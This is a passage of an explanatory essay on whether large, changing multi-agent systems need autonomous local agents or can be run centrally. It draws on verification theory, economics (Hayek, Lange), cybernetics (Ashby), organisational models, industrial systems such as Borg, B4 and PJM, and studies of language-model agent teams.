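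In an open system, the designer may not know how many agents will take part. In *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, Apt and Kozen (1986) studied the problem of checking an existing design for every size. Given a required property and a recipe that produces a finite system for each number *n*, the task is to decide whether the system has the property for every *n*. A computer can check all the states for any one *n*, given enough time. But Apt and Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every recipe, whether the system has the property for every *n*.

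Their result also depends on Turing's. For each *n*, a recipe can produce a system that carries out the first *n* steps of a computation and raises an alarm if the computation ends. The alarm stays silent for every *n* only if the computation never ends. A designer can therefore test a protocol with 10, 100 and 1,000 couriers and still have no general method for ruling out a failure with 1,001.

But many real protocols are regular enough that a method exists for verifying them at any size. *Reasoning about Rings* (Emerson and Namjoshi, 1995) studies identical processes that pass a token around a ring, where holding the token gives a process permission to act. It proves that, for several kinds of property, checking a ring of at most five processes is enough to determine whether the property holds in all larger rings. Suppose the couriers used such a token to decide who may enter the bridge.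 A designer could then verify the rule for ten thousand couriers by checking five, as long as newcomers ran the same program.

### Dividing the problem into nearly separate parts

Jennings accepted that complex systems are nearly decomposable, an idea from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a disturbance, temperatures even out quickly within a room, but differences between rooms last much longer. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it responds to the average temperature of the other rooms but hardly to the temperatures of their individual cubicles.

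Near decomposability greatly reduces the designer's work. Suppose a hundred couriers, each with a choice of ten routes, are split evenly among ten districts and rarely meet couriers from other districts. The designer can then plan each district separately, which leaves 10¹⁰ possible plans per district, or 10¹¹ in all, instead of 10¹⁰⁰. The designer also needs a rough plan for traffic between districts. But if all the couriers have to use the same narrow bridge, planning the districts separately may send them all there at the same time.

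Structure can also make problems with divided information easier to solve. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of decentralised problems with complexities ranging from NEXP down to P. In one class, each agent sees its own state fully and cannot affect the others' movements or observations, although the team's reward may depend on all of them together. An agent's past observations then give no information about the others that the designer didn't already have, so its policy can depend on the time and its current state instead of its whole history. Such a policy is short enough to check quickly, and the problem becomes NP-complete. For some tasks in which agents work towards fixed goals, the paper gives polynomial-time algorithms.

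### Replacing a crowd with its average

With very many similar agents, a designer can sometimes ignore individuals and plan for the crowd as a whole. This is the mean-field method, whose name comes from physics. A designer could apply it to the couriers as follows:

1. Assume how crowded each street will be at each time of day.
2. Work out the best plan for one typical courier under those conditions.
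3. Calculate how crowded the streets would be if everyone followed that plan.
4. Adjust the assumption and repeat until the assumed and calculated crowding agree.

The designer solves a problem for one courier and a crowd, whatever the crowd's size. If each courier independently has a 50 per cent chance of using the bridge in a given hour, the share who use it typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points with 100 couriers and 0.5 percentage points with 10,000. The average therefore describes the larger crowd more accurately.

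In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) applied this idea to agents that each pursue their own interest. Under their conditions, the amount any one agent could gain by abandoning its mean-field plan shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In such systems, size makes good design easier, although the first step of the argument suggests it would make it harder.

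The method works only if agents fall into a few types and each has little influence on the whole. It can predict how many couriers will reach the bridge at nine, but it can't determine which of two couriers facing each other should back up. Repeating the four steps may not converge, or may give different answers depending on the starting assumptions. *Distributed Design of Ultra Large-Scale Control Systems* (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2025) mentions related methods that treat a huge network as a continuum. The amount of computation they need doesn't depend on the number of subsystems, but they usually involve partial differential equations, which can be hard to solve.

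### Designing control systems for tens of thousands of parts

Pedroso and colleagues distinguish the design phase, which produces the control laws, from the working phase, in which the subsystems apply them. Most distributed control methods divide the work only in the working phase, while a single computer with information about the whole network still produces the design. Pedroso and colleagues call a system "ultra large-scale" once this centralized design is no longer feasible.

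The running example is a constellation of satellites that must keep its shape. A standard method, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), balances deviations from the target against the effort of correcting them. The number of operations needed to compute the best LQR controller grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of satellites. If a cubic method took a thousandth of a second for 100 satellites, it would take nearly 21 hours for 42,000, the projected size of SpaceX's Starlink constellation. A company could accept that delay once, but not every time a satellite failed. Faster computers would increase the number of satellites the method could handle, but they would make little difference to a search that grows exponentially.

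Designing a large network centrally can take too much memory. *From Data to Sliding Mode Control of Uncertain Large-Scale Networks* (2025) compares a central design with one assembled from separate designs for the subsystems. In a network of *N* identical subsystems, the number of quantities that the central method must choose grows as *N*², and its memory use grows as *N*⁴. Going from 10 to 1,000 subsystems therefore multiplies memory use by 100 million. With the assembled design, the number of quantities per subsystem stays constant, so the total number of quantities grows only a hundredfold.

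Divided information also makes controllers harder to design. Pedroso and colleagues cite Witsenhausen's 1968 proof that the best controller for a linear system with Gaussian noise may be nonlinear when different controllers have different information. Finding a good distributed controller becomes tractable under a condition called quadratic invariance. One way to satisfy it is to let messages travel at least as fast as the physical effects of the controllers' actions. Pedroso and colleagues report that real systems rarely satisfy quadratic invariance.

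One proposal is that the subsystems should do the design work too, and that no subsystem's computing, memory or number of links should grow without limit as others join. A group of vehicles that only have to gather somewhere can meet these requirements. Each vehicle repeatedly moves part of the way towards its neighbours, and they all meet if the network is connected and the moves are not too large. Each can set its own step size without a model of the whole group, so no central designer is needed if an adequate rule is enough. Finding the best rule, such as the one that best balances speed against fuel, is generally a much harder optimisation problem, and the known exact solutions for special cases require information about the whole network.

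Another approach, similar to Simon's example of the rooms, divides the network into clusters and treats each cluster's influence on the others as a disturbance. It works well if the links between clusters are weak but can perform poorly otherwise. Somebody also has to redraw the clusters when conditions change, and existing methods for doing so use information about the whole system.

Pedroso and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not adequately meet their requirements. Most of the applications they list, including drone swarms, irrigation and power grids, were still concepts, demonstrations in controlled settings, or systems with few parts.

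Recent mathematics gives some reason to expect that local designs can perform well. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Response Decay for Near-Optimal Distributed LQR via System Level Synthesis*, started from the best centralised LQR controller and asked how much of it depends on distant information. They consider a disturbance at one node of a network and its effect, under that controller, on a node *d* links away after *t* steps. The effect is at most

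*C* · ρ^(*t* + *c* · max(0, *d* − *vt*)),

where ρ is less than 1 and *v* limits how many links an influence can cross in one step. The effect fades exponentially with time, and it is smaller still at nodes that the influence has barely had time to reach. The constants *C*, ρ and *c* don't depend on the size of the network.

A controller that ignores these tiny distant effects loses little. If each extra link of communication range halved the loss, ten more links would cut it about a thousandfold, whether the network had a hundred nodes or a million. The memory each node needs behaves similarly. Zhou and Matias bound the average loss per node, so the total loss can still grow with the size of the network.

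The result assumes that each node directly affects only others within a fixed distance, and that the system remains equally easy to stabilise as it grows. The guarantee that range and memory need not grow with the network also applies only if the number of nodes within a given distance rises slowly as that distance increases. A street grid has 221 crossings within ten blocks of any crossing, including the crossing itself, while a network where every node branches into three new ones has 88,573 nodes within ten links of the root. "Local" information in the branching network could therefore come from most of the system.

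Designers may also be able to choose who communicates with whom. Choosing ten links to add from 100 candidates gives about 17 trillion combinations. To avoid trying each one, Noh and Han (2026), in *Communication Architecture Co-Design for Distributed Control via System Level Synthesis*, let the controller use all the candidate links but add a penalty for each, so the optimisation drops links that bring too little benefit. The resulting problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. But it only approximates the original problem, so the links it selects may not be the best possible set. In tests on unstable networks, Noh and Han report that their method found valuable links more effectively than standard search methods using similar amounts of computation.

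All these methods assume that somebody knows how the subsystems work, which may not be true when the subsystems have different owners. *Consensus-Based Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis* (2026) describes a procedure in which agents design their local controllers together without revealing their own dynamics. The procedure produced controllers for a simulated two-dimensional drone swarm. Rival courier firms could use a similar procedure to coordinate their robots without disclosing how the robots work, but each firm would still have to agree to take part and install the resulting controllers.

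### Designing by trial

The Dec-POMDP and the control methods start from a model of how agents respond. Designers of language-model teams don't have one, because nobody can tabulate the probability of every reply a language model might give. Some therefore use a program to search for a good team by trial and error. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) represents a team's workflow as computer code in which some steps call a language model. Another language model proposes changes to the code, and the search tests each version on sample problems and builds on those that score well. Across six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering, the workflows it found scored 5.7 per cent higher on average than those of earlier methods.

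*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) searches over both the agents' instructions and the connections between them. It first improves the instructions for small building blocks, such as agents that vote, criticise an answer or debate. It then searches for a good arrangement of the blocks and finally adjusts the instructions for the whole team.

Both methods design small teams with a single owner for well-defined problems, so these teams are very different from the open networks Jennings had in mind. But the methods show that a designer can get useful joint behaviour without foreseeing each interaction, by testing candidate designs and keeping the ones that work. However, a test score is good evidence only for tasks that resemble the samples. If the team is later given a different kind of task, its agents may interact in ways that did not occur in testing.

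## Whether one controller can run a large, changing system

Unlike a designer, a controller doesn't have to foresee a jam on the bridge. It can send couriers another way once the jam forms. According to the second step of the argument, though, a central controller in a large, changing system is usually too slow to do this.

### Knowledge on the spot

The best-known case for that view comes from economics, in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek asked whether one authority should plan a whole economy or many people should each plan their own part. He thought the answer depended on which arrangement would make fuller use of what people know. A panel of experts may well hold the best scientific knowledge, but a lot of useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers and needs up-to-date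 knowledge of which ones have room.

Many such facts are out of date by the time a central board has collected them, combined them and issued orders. Others never reach the board in a usable form. Statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. A dispatcher's map can show that a courier is 200 metres from an address, but it probably doesn't show that the caretaker there lets couriers use the back stairs until four o'clock. Faster communication would reduce the delay, but the dispatcher still wouldn't know about the back stairs unless somebody thought to report it.

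Hayek's case against central planning is closely tied to change. He writes that comprehensive planning would be a much less formidable task if planners could lay down detailed plans for long periods and stick to them.

He also accepts that the person on the spot can't decide well from local facts alone, so his decentralised economy still depends on a signal that connects everyone and supplies the missing information. In a market, that signal is price. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A toll on the bridge that rose with the length of the queue would work similarly, because couriers with urgent parcels would pay it and the others would go round.

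His article contains no measurements. It concerns whole economies, where people also have different aims, and only they know how important each aim is. A courier firm with a single owner largely avoids the problem of differing aims.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, argued in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. He replied to Hayek again in an essay published in 1967, after Lange's death, and argued that computers had made even this trial and error unnecessary. Economists can describe the balance of supply and demand as a set of simultaneous equations, and Lange expected a computer to solve them in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old-fashioned computer for the same equations, one that worked slowly, swung back and forth and might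 never settle. He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that the market had a greater capacity.

Hayek had already answered this argument in a 1945 article. Solving the equations requires data about what every producer could make and what every buyer wants, and nobody ever has all of it. He writes that to suppose a single mind has it is "to assume the problem away". Even a computer that decides instantly can't speed up the dispatcher's reports and commands, or use information that nobody reported.

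Reporting has also improved since then, because phones, scanners and sensors now transmit many facts that a person once had to notice and write down. Hayek's objection therefore applies less to a system whose instruments capture more of the relevant knowledge, and capture it faster.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

Critics of central control also appeal to the law of requisite variety, which *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents as a game. One player chooses a disturbance. The other sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome for each combination. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the second player cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. For example, with twelve disturbances and three responses, there are at least four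 different outcomes.

This is because, under the condition, each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance. Three responses can therefore produce that outcome for at most three of the twelve disturbances, so covering all twelve takes at least four outcomes. A controller who wants the same result every time needs at least twelve responses. Even twelve may not be enough, because the table may not contain the result she wants for every disturbance.

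Ashby also writes the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Twelve disturbances have about 3.58 bits of variety and three responses have about 1.58, so at least 2 bits, or four outcomes, remain.

The condition rules out many ordinary situations. A waterproof bag keeps parcels dry in drizzle, heavy rain and hail, so one response gives the same outcome for three disturbances. Ashby extends the law to cover such cases. If the same outcome can occur up to four times under each response, the minimum number of outcomes for twelve disturbances and three responses falls from four to one.

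Ashby's law of requisite variety treats a regulator as a communication channel, which can't counter more variety than it can carry. Ashby applied the law to dictators. He wrote that, by this law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, although people commonly said his control was total. He added that this conclusion still had to be tested.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter, so he receives 576,000 bits a day. He can dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day. The enemy's total variety is ten million bits a day, so the general can't counter every manoeuvre.

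The general is limited because he is one person with a slow telegraph. A central controller can also be a staff of hundreds or a computer, and the law doesn't depend on how many deciders produce the responses. Suppose each of 100 couriers meets one of twelve disturbances, and each disturbance needs its own response. There are 12¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. A dispatcher who broadcasts one of twelve orders to everybody has only twelve responses, which is far too few. A dispatching program that sends each courier a separate command has 12¹⁰⁰, as many as the couriers would have if they decided for themselves. Each round of commands needs about 360 bits, less than a short text message. The law therefore counts against uniform orders and narrow channels, and a central controller can avoid both.

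*Multiscale Variety in Complex Systems* (2004) points out that Ashby's law doesn't consider how components must act together. Some subtasks need many components to act in concert, so the paper adds a requirement about the scale of a response. It uses this generalised law to argue that central control is inadequate, a conclusion the original law doesn't support.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply the law to people who supervise fleets of AI agents in companies, a case closer to that of the general. They require the variety a human team can handle, multiplied by what its tools add, to match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They argue that unaided people fail this test, and they propose giving supervisors better tools. The limits of human review are a serious problem, but they don't show that a program couldn't direct the fleet.

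In Ashby's game, the responding player sees the current disturbance before choosing. But in a changing system, a dispatcher whose reports are several minutes old may be responding to a disturbance that has already passed.

### How size makes information older

Combining reports takes longer when there are more of them, even if the organisation hires more staff. Suppose it takes one minute to combine two reports. One person needs 63 minutes to combine 64 of them. If 32 people each combine a pair, 16 people then combine the results in pairs, and so on, the job takes six minutes. Combining 1,024 reports in the same way takes ten minutes. More staff can't shorten this further, because each round has to wait for the one before. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, studied organisations in these terms, treating managers as processors of limited capacity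 and measuring efficiency by the number of managers and the delay before a decision takes effect.

Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, asks what the delay costs. In his model, offices divide a resource among "shops" whose needs keep changing. An office that divides it among *s* units, using information of age *L*, contributes a value of

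σ²(*s* − 1)*b*^*L*,

where σ² measures how volatile the shops' needs are. The number *b* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well information still describes the situation one period later, so a low *b* means fast change. If one office serves all *n* shops directly, its information has age

*L* = µ(α + log *n*),

where µ is the time managers take over a unit of work and α covers work that doesn't grow with the number of shops, such as passing decisions down.

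The table applies these formulas with µ and α both equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2. It gives the value per shop as a share of σ², before paying the managers.

| Organisation | Fast change (*b* = 0.9) | Slow change (*b* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| One office, 8 shops | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| One office, 64 shops | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| One office, 1,024 shops | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Head office over 32 offices with 32 shops each | 0.52 | 0.94 |

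When conditions change fast, a single office does much worse with 1,024 shops than with eight. When they change slowly, it does better with 1,024 than with eight, and better still with 64. Speeding up the managers has the same effect as slowing the changes in conditions. If the managers worked ten times faster, an organisation in the fast-changing column would score almost exactly the same as one in the slow-changing column.

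Delegation also helps. In the bottom row, the head office divides the resource among the 32 offices using information 12 periods old, and each office divides its share using information only 6 periods old. Under fast change, this raises the value per shop from 0.31 to 0.52. Van Zandt finds that faster change makes the best organisations smaller and more internally decentralised, while faster processing does the opposite.

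In this model, delay alone doesn't limit the size of an organisation that can keep adding levels, because a loose head office over several independent organisations always adds some value. But running the head office may cost more than the value it adds, so the limit on size comes from delay and cost together. In the fast-changing example, the head office accounts for less than 2 per cent of the total value, so the 32 offices do better on their own if running it costs more than that.

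The advantages of size can outweigh the drawback of using older information. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, analyse a firm that forecasts the total demand from many sales offices. A larger firm benefits because independent ups and downs in demand partly cancel, and because news from one office may help it predict demand at another. But the time it spends on one office's news delays its work on the rest.

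Comparing the firm with one that pays for data but processes it instantly isolates that loss. Under one set of assumptions, the instant firm has the same average costs at any size, because it can copy what a one-office firm does for each office and add up the results. The firm that needs time to add them up eventually does worse as it grows. Under other assumptions, a larger firm has the advantage despite the delay, because it can copy a small firm's procedure and base its decision on fresh reports from some offices and older reports from others.

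Van Zandt and Radner had little evidence from real firms beyond case studies, and what they had was hard to interpret. One study they cite linked information technology to smaller firms, although one might expect faster processing to let firms grow. They suggest that the technology may also have made each firm's environment change faster.

These models describe people who read long reports and draw conclusions from them. A computer may take milliseconds over each step, but according to Interconnects' *Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*, a researcher's blog post, central computation grows with the square of the number of agents or worse. At that rate, going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies the work by at least 10,000.

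### Centres that run large systems

Google nevertheless uses central control for B4, the private network between its data centres. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes a central program that collects the demand between sites, calculates how much traffic to send along each path, and instructs the switches. The program groups traffic by site to keep the calculation manageable, and the network had about a dozen sites at the time. Operators of long-distance networks typically used only 30 to 40 per cent of their capacity, to leave room for surges and failures, whereas B4's links averaged about 70 per cent over long periods. Google could run its links this full partly because it also controlled the applications sending the traffic and could slow down a bulk copy when something more urgent needed the bandwidth.

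*B4 and After* (Hong, Mandal and colleagues, 2018) reports that the network grew to 33 sites and carried a hundred times more traffic within about five years, and that the engineers had to add more hierarchy to handle this growth. Microsoft designed a similar system, SWAN, whose central controller sets new routes every five minutes. In tests on a prototype and in simulations of two real networks, it carried 60 per cent more traffic than the usual method.

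B4 leaves the quickest reactions to the switches. When a link breaks, the switches beside it stop using it within milliseconds, without waiting for central instructions. If the central traffic program fails, the switches keep following its last instructions.

Cluster schedulers, which decide which computer in a data centre runs which program, manage many more components. *Large-Scale Cluster Management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's scheduler. A single controller, kept in five copies in case one fails, typically manages a "cell" of about 10,000 machines, and some cells receive more than 10,000 new tasks a minute. The controller checks the state of every machine every few seconds. One pass through the waiting tasks usually takes less than half a second.

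Borg achieves this speed by accepting good assignments instead of searching for the best ones. For each task, it examines machines in random order until it has found enough suitable ones, then chooses among them. With this and other shortcuts, Borg could schedule a cell's entire workload from scratch in a few hundred seconds. When the engineers switched the shortcuts off, scheduling the same workload hadn't finished after three days.

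Borg also handles old information with little overhead. Its scheduler works from a copy of the cell's state that may be slightly out of date. If an assignment no longer fits, the controller rejects it and the scheduler tries again on the next pass. Old reports do much less harm when the centre can detect and correct a mistake within a second. The dispatcher in the town has no such protection, because her courier discovers that a bridge is blocked only after making the trip.

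Central scheduling also lets Google mix urgent services and background work on the same machines. Verma and colleagues calculated that separating them would take 20 to 30 per cent more machines in the median cell. A program on each machine starts tasks, restarts those that fail, and keeps them running if it loses contact with the central controller. Clusters have since grown, and in November 2025 Google reported an experimental one of 130,000 machines running Kubernetes, an open-source system developed from its experience with Borg.

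Electricity dispatch is a harder test, because the power stations belong to many companies. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen American states and Washington, D.C., serves about 67 million people, and demand on its grid reached roughly 160 gigawatts in June 2025. The companies submit offers stating how much they would charge for different amounts of power. About every five minutes, a central program finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the lines, and sends each plant an output target.

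These offers partly address Hayek's objection. An operator may know that one of its boilers is not running normally today, and it can reflect that in its price without explaining the problem to anyone. The central computer then solves the kind of problem Lange had in mind, using numbers from people on the spot.

Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, measured the effects of adopting such markets in parts of the United States between 1999 and 2012. Previously, each utility dispatched the plants in its own area and traded with its neighbours. The markets replaced several of these smaller centres with a larger one, which reduced production costs by about 5 per cent by moving output among existing plants.

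Even so, five minutes is too long to wait when a power station suddenly fails. Automatic signals adjust some plants every few seconds, and before these arrive, governors on the turbines respond to the change in the grid's frequency. A governor needs no message from the centre because it can measure the frequency locally.

Of these systems, warehouse robots are the most similar to the couriers. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots across more than 300 sites. That averages about 3,300 per site, so no single controller has to plan a million paths. Amazon expected a new AI model for coordinating the fleet to shorten the robots' travel times by 10 per cent.

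*Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that repeatedly plans paths for a whole fleet but resolves collisions only a limited number of steps ahead, since new jobs will soon change the later part of the plan. In simulation, the method handled up to 1,000 robots that filled 39 per cent of the free floor space. The League of Robot Runners, a competition that began in 2023, gave planning programs one second per step for as many as 10,000 simulated robots. A real robot still has to control its own motors and stop if something falls in front of it.

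### What the working centres rely on

These systems are large and constantly changing, so neither property is enough to rule out central control. Change does limit what the centre can do. In the networks, clusters and power grids, components handle the fastest events themselves, as they must when a response is needed before a message could travel to the centre and back. The second step of the argument therefore holds for particular decisions but not for whole systems.

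The working centres also depend on conditions that don't hold in an open system, the subject of the argument's third step. Their components send reports in a standard form and generally do what the centre tells them. Google and Amazon can insist on this because they own the equipment, and PJM can because its members have accepted binding rules.

A single controller can also handle a changing membership. Machines fail, leave and return in a Borg cell every day, but each one belongs to Google and runs Google's software. The power plants in PJM have many owners, but new plants can't join at will. American power projects that began operating in 2023 typically did so nearly five years after applying for a grid connection. Neither system has to handle unknown participants who join whenever they like, report in their own way and have no obligations to the controller.

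Inside B4, Google decides which path its data takes. When it hands data to one of the tens of thousands of independently run networks that make up the Internet, it can choose which neighbour receives the data, but the neighbour chooses where to send it next. The equipment and the type of work are similar on both sides, and the main difference is who has authority. The Internet is also far larger than B4, but even with a single neighbour, Google couldn't choose the route beyond it.

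Binding rules don't guarantee obedience either. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, a Spanish government report blamed the grid operator for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage. It also found that some plants that were supposed to control voltage had not responded as required.

Companies are more likely to publish accounts of central systems that work than of those they abandoned, so these examples can't show how often central control succeeds. But they suggest that size and change are smaller obstacles to central control than unfamiliar members that belong to different owners.

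Even then, a central controller may be able to do the calculations. Ride-hailing companies match drivers with passengers centrally, although drivers log on and off when they like. Since drivers can turn down a trip, the company also has to give them a reason to accept it.

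## Whether autonomous local agents are necessary, and whether they suffice

The fifth step of the argument is that autonomous local agents must decide whatever nobody can decide globally. A slow centre is a good reason for local action, but local action doesn't have to be autonomous. The governors on a power grid's turbines, for example, act locally but only follow a fixed rule.

### How much an agent may decide

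A courier firm could leave its couriers more or less discretion:

- Under a fixed local rule, a courier waits whenever she sees someone on the bridge. What she observes settles what she does.
- With discretion over means, she has to take a particular parcel to a particular address next, but she picks the streets.
- With discretion over plans, she receives the day's parcels and decides their order, which ones to trade with a colleague, and what to do when something goes wrong.
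- With discretion over goals, she decides whether to deliver parcels at all, and for whom.

The boundary between autonomous agents and agents that follow fixed rules is blurred, because every computer program follows rules of some kind. A robot that always takes the street with the shortest queue follows a fixed rule, even if its route changes every day. A useful measure of autonomy is how much the designer has settled beforehand. An agent has little discretion if the designer could work out its action from what it observes. An agent that runs on a language model usually has more, because its instructions leave many actions open.

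Jennings and Bussmann (2003) define an agent as a system that acts flexibly and autonomously "to meet its design objectives". On this definition the designer sets the main objectives, although Jennings and Bussmann also expect agents to adopt new goals when opportunities arise. Their case for autonomy is that designers can't foresee every interaction. This argument supports letting agents choose their means, and perhaps their plans, but not their ultimate goals.

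Ants can find short routes with very little discretion. Each ant lays a chemical trail as it walks and tends to follow the stronger trail at a fork. Goss, Aron and colleagues (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, connected a nest to food by a bridge with a long branch and a short one. Ants on the short branch returned sooner, so its trail grew stronger faster, and soon most of the traffic went that way without any ant having compared the branches. But when the researchers opened the short branch half an hour after the long one, most ants, following the same rule, kept using the long branch because its trail was already strong.

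### Between one centre and autonomous agents

Even if one controller can't make every decision, a designer can use a hierarchy, for example, instead of a population of autonomous equals. In Van Zandt's model, a head office over smaller offices coped better with fast change than a single office did.

Another option is to plan centrally and handle delays locally. Warehouse robots rarely keep exactly to a timetable, because some move more slowly than planned. In *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) keep the central plan but relax its exact times. The plan fixes the order in which robots pass through each spot, and a robot moves on once the robots ahead of it in that order have gone through. If one robot is slow, those behind it wait without colliding. Meanwhile, the planner can work on the next plan. The robots handle delays without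 choosing their own routes, although a robot that breaks down completely will hold up the others until a new plan arrives.

A designer can also separate planning from execution, so that some agents divide up the job and others carry out the pieces. All these arrangements use local decisions, but none requires agents to choose their own goals. The fifth step leaves them out because it rests on the assumption that if one all-purpose controller fails, every kind of central direction fails too.

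### A production line that runs on bids

Jennings's general account of factory agents gave no figures, but his later article with Bussmann, about a DaimlerChrysler production line for cylinder heads in Stuttgart, gives some. Jennings and Bussmann reject a central controller because it would take too long to build and maintain an up-to-date picture of the whole line. It would also slow the line down, and its failure would stop everything.

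Instead, each part, machine and conveyor switch has its own agent. They work as follows:

1. When a part enters the line or leaves a machine, its agent invites suitable machines, normally those further along, to bid for the next operations.
2. A machine's agent bids if the machine can do the work and has room. The bid states how many parts the machine is already responsible for and how many of the required operations it can do.
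3. The part's agent prefers the machine with the fewest parts, and then the one that can do the most operations.
4. The switches send the part towards its machine, or another way if the direct exit is blocked. A part that has to take a detour gains priority at later switches, so it can't go round in circles for ever.

DaimlerChrysler simulated the system with real product types, processing times and patterns of machine failure. A typical set-up had 36 machines, and output reached about 99.7 per cent of the theoretical optimum. The company then installed the system as a bypass beside an existing production line. Performance tests there matched the simulations, and by 2003 the bypass had been in routine use for more than two years.

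This is good evidence that local decisions can run a production line well. It is weaker evidence that a central controller would have done worse, because the article reports no result for one on the same equipment. The layout also helped, since at least two machines could do each operation and the conveyors let parts bypass a busy machine or circle until it was free. A central controller could have used that flexibility too. The objections to central controllers have also weakened since 2003, as central schedulers such as Google's Borg show.

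The agents on the line had little autonomy. A machine's agent never turned down work for reasons of its own, and a part's agent ranked every set of bids the same way. DaimlerChrysler also owned all of them. Jennings and Bussmann acknowledge that single ownership made it easier to get the overall behaviour they wanted, and that producing predictable behaviour across several organisations was still a research problem.

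In their other case, the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola used seven agents on five computers to help its engineers after a fault in the transmission network. One agent diagnosed the fault from precisely timed alarms, some of which could be lost when the communication channels were full. Another used alarms timed only to within five seconds. These two agents exchanged hypotheses, and if one agent failed, the other could still offer a diagnosis. Another agent planned how to restore the supply, and an engineer could change the plan. The agents were useful because they had different information, but a person still made the final decision.

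### Teams of language models

With language-model agents, researchers can change the structure of a team while keeping the models, tools and tasks the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate one another. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task and checks the results. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but the other agents can send some messages directly to each other.

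The study covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the six sets and the relative change from that rate for three kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
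| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a short chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. On the sixth set, which used a computer's command line, centralised teams did 19.2 per cent worse than a single agent and independent teams did 1.7 per cent better.

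The type of task mattered much more than whether a team had a central orchestrator. Averaged over all the tasks, decentralised teams, whose agents checked one another's work, succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time. Centralised teams, whose orchestrator checked the work, succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, and single agents 46.6 per cent. Independent teams, whose agents worked in parallel without either kind of check, succeeded only 37.0 per cent of the time.

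Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The ratio of failed tasks to those of a single agent was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success once the analysis included other features of the teams.

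The most robust finding is that extra agents tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If the same threshold applies to newer models, teams of this kind will help with fewer of these tasks as single agents improve. But every arrangement was limited to the same total computation, so teams used some of it on messages, while a single agent could use it on the task. A company willing to pay for more computation might see larger gains from teams. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so their individual results are imprecise.

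The teams were also small, with up to four agents in the main experiments and nine in a further test. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications, they used the fewest tokens (units of text) per agent in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination increased the number of tokens used per agent. Token use doesn't measure quality, so the best team size for quality could be different.

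*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) is more favourable to self-organisation. In one arrangement, a coordinator gave each agent a role and the agents then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked one after another in a fixed order, and each read the earlier agents' finished work before choosing its own role or deciding not to take part. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The gaps were similar with two other models.

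In a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, the agents did worst when they had complete freedom and all chose at the same time. They scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator and 0.724 in the fixed order. They often took on the same role because they couldn't see one another's current choices.

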